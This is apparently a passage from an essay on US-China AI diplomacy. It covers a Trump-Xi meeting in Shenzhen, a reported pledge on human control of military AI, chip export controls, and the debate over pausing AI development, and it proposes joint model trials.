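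Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. During the same visit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

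American politics could change this. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and VOA quotes one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, who wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But even Dario Amodei, who wants binding rules, wrote on 30 November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Lifland, who quotes him, wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate with China.

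Given this record, the two governments are unlikely to agree to halt training whenever a trial is inconclusive. A joint trial, with a promise not to publish the tested model's weights before the result, would require much less of them and would fit the exchange Bessent described. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
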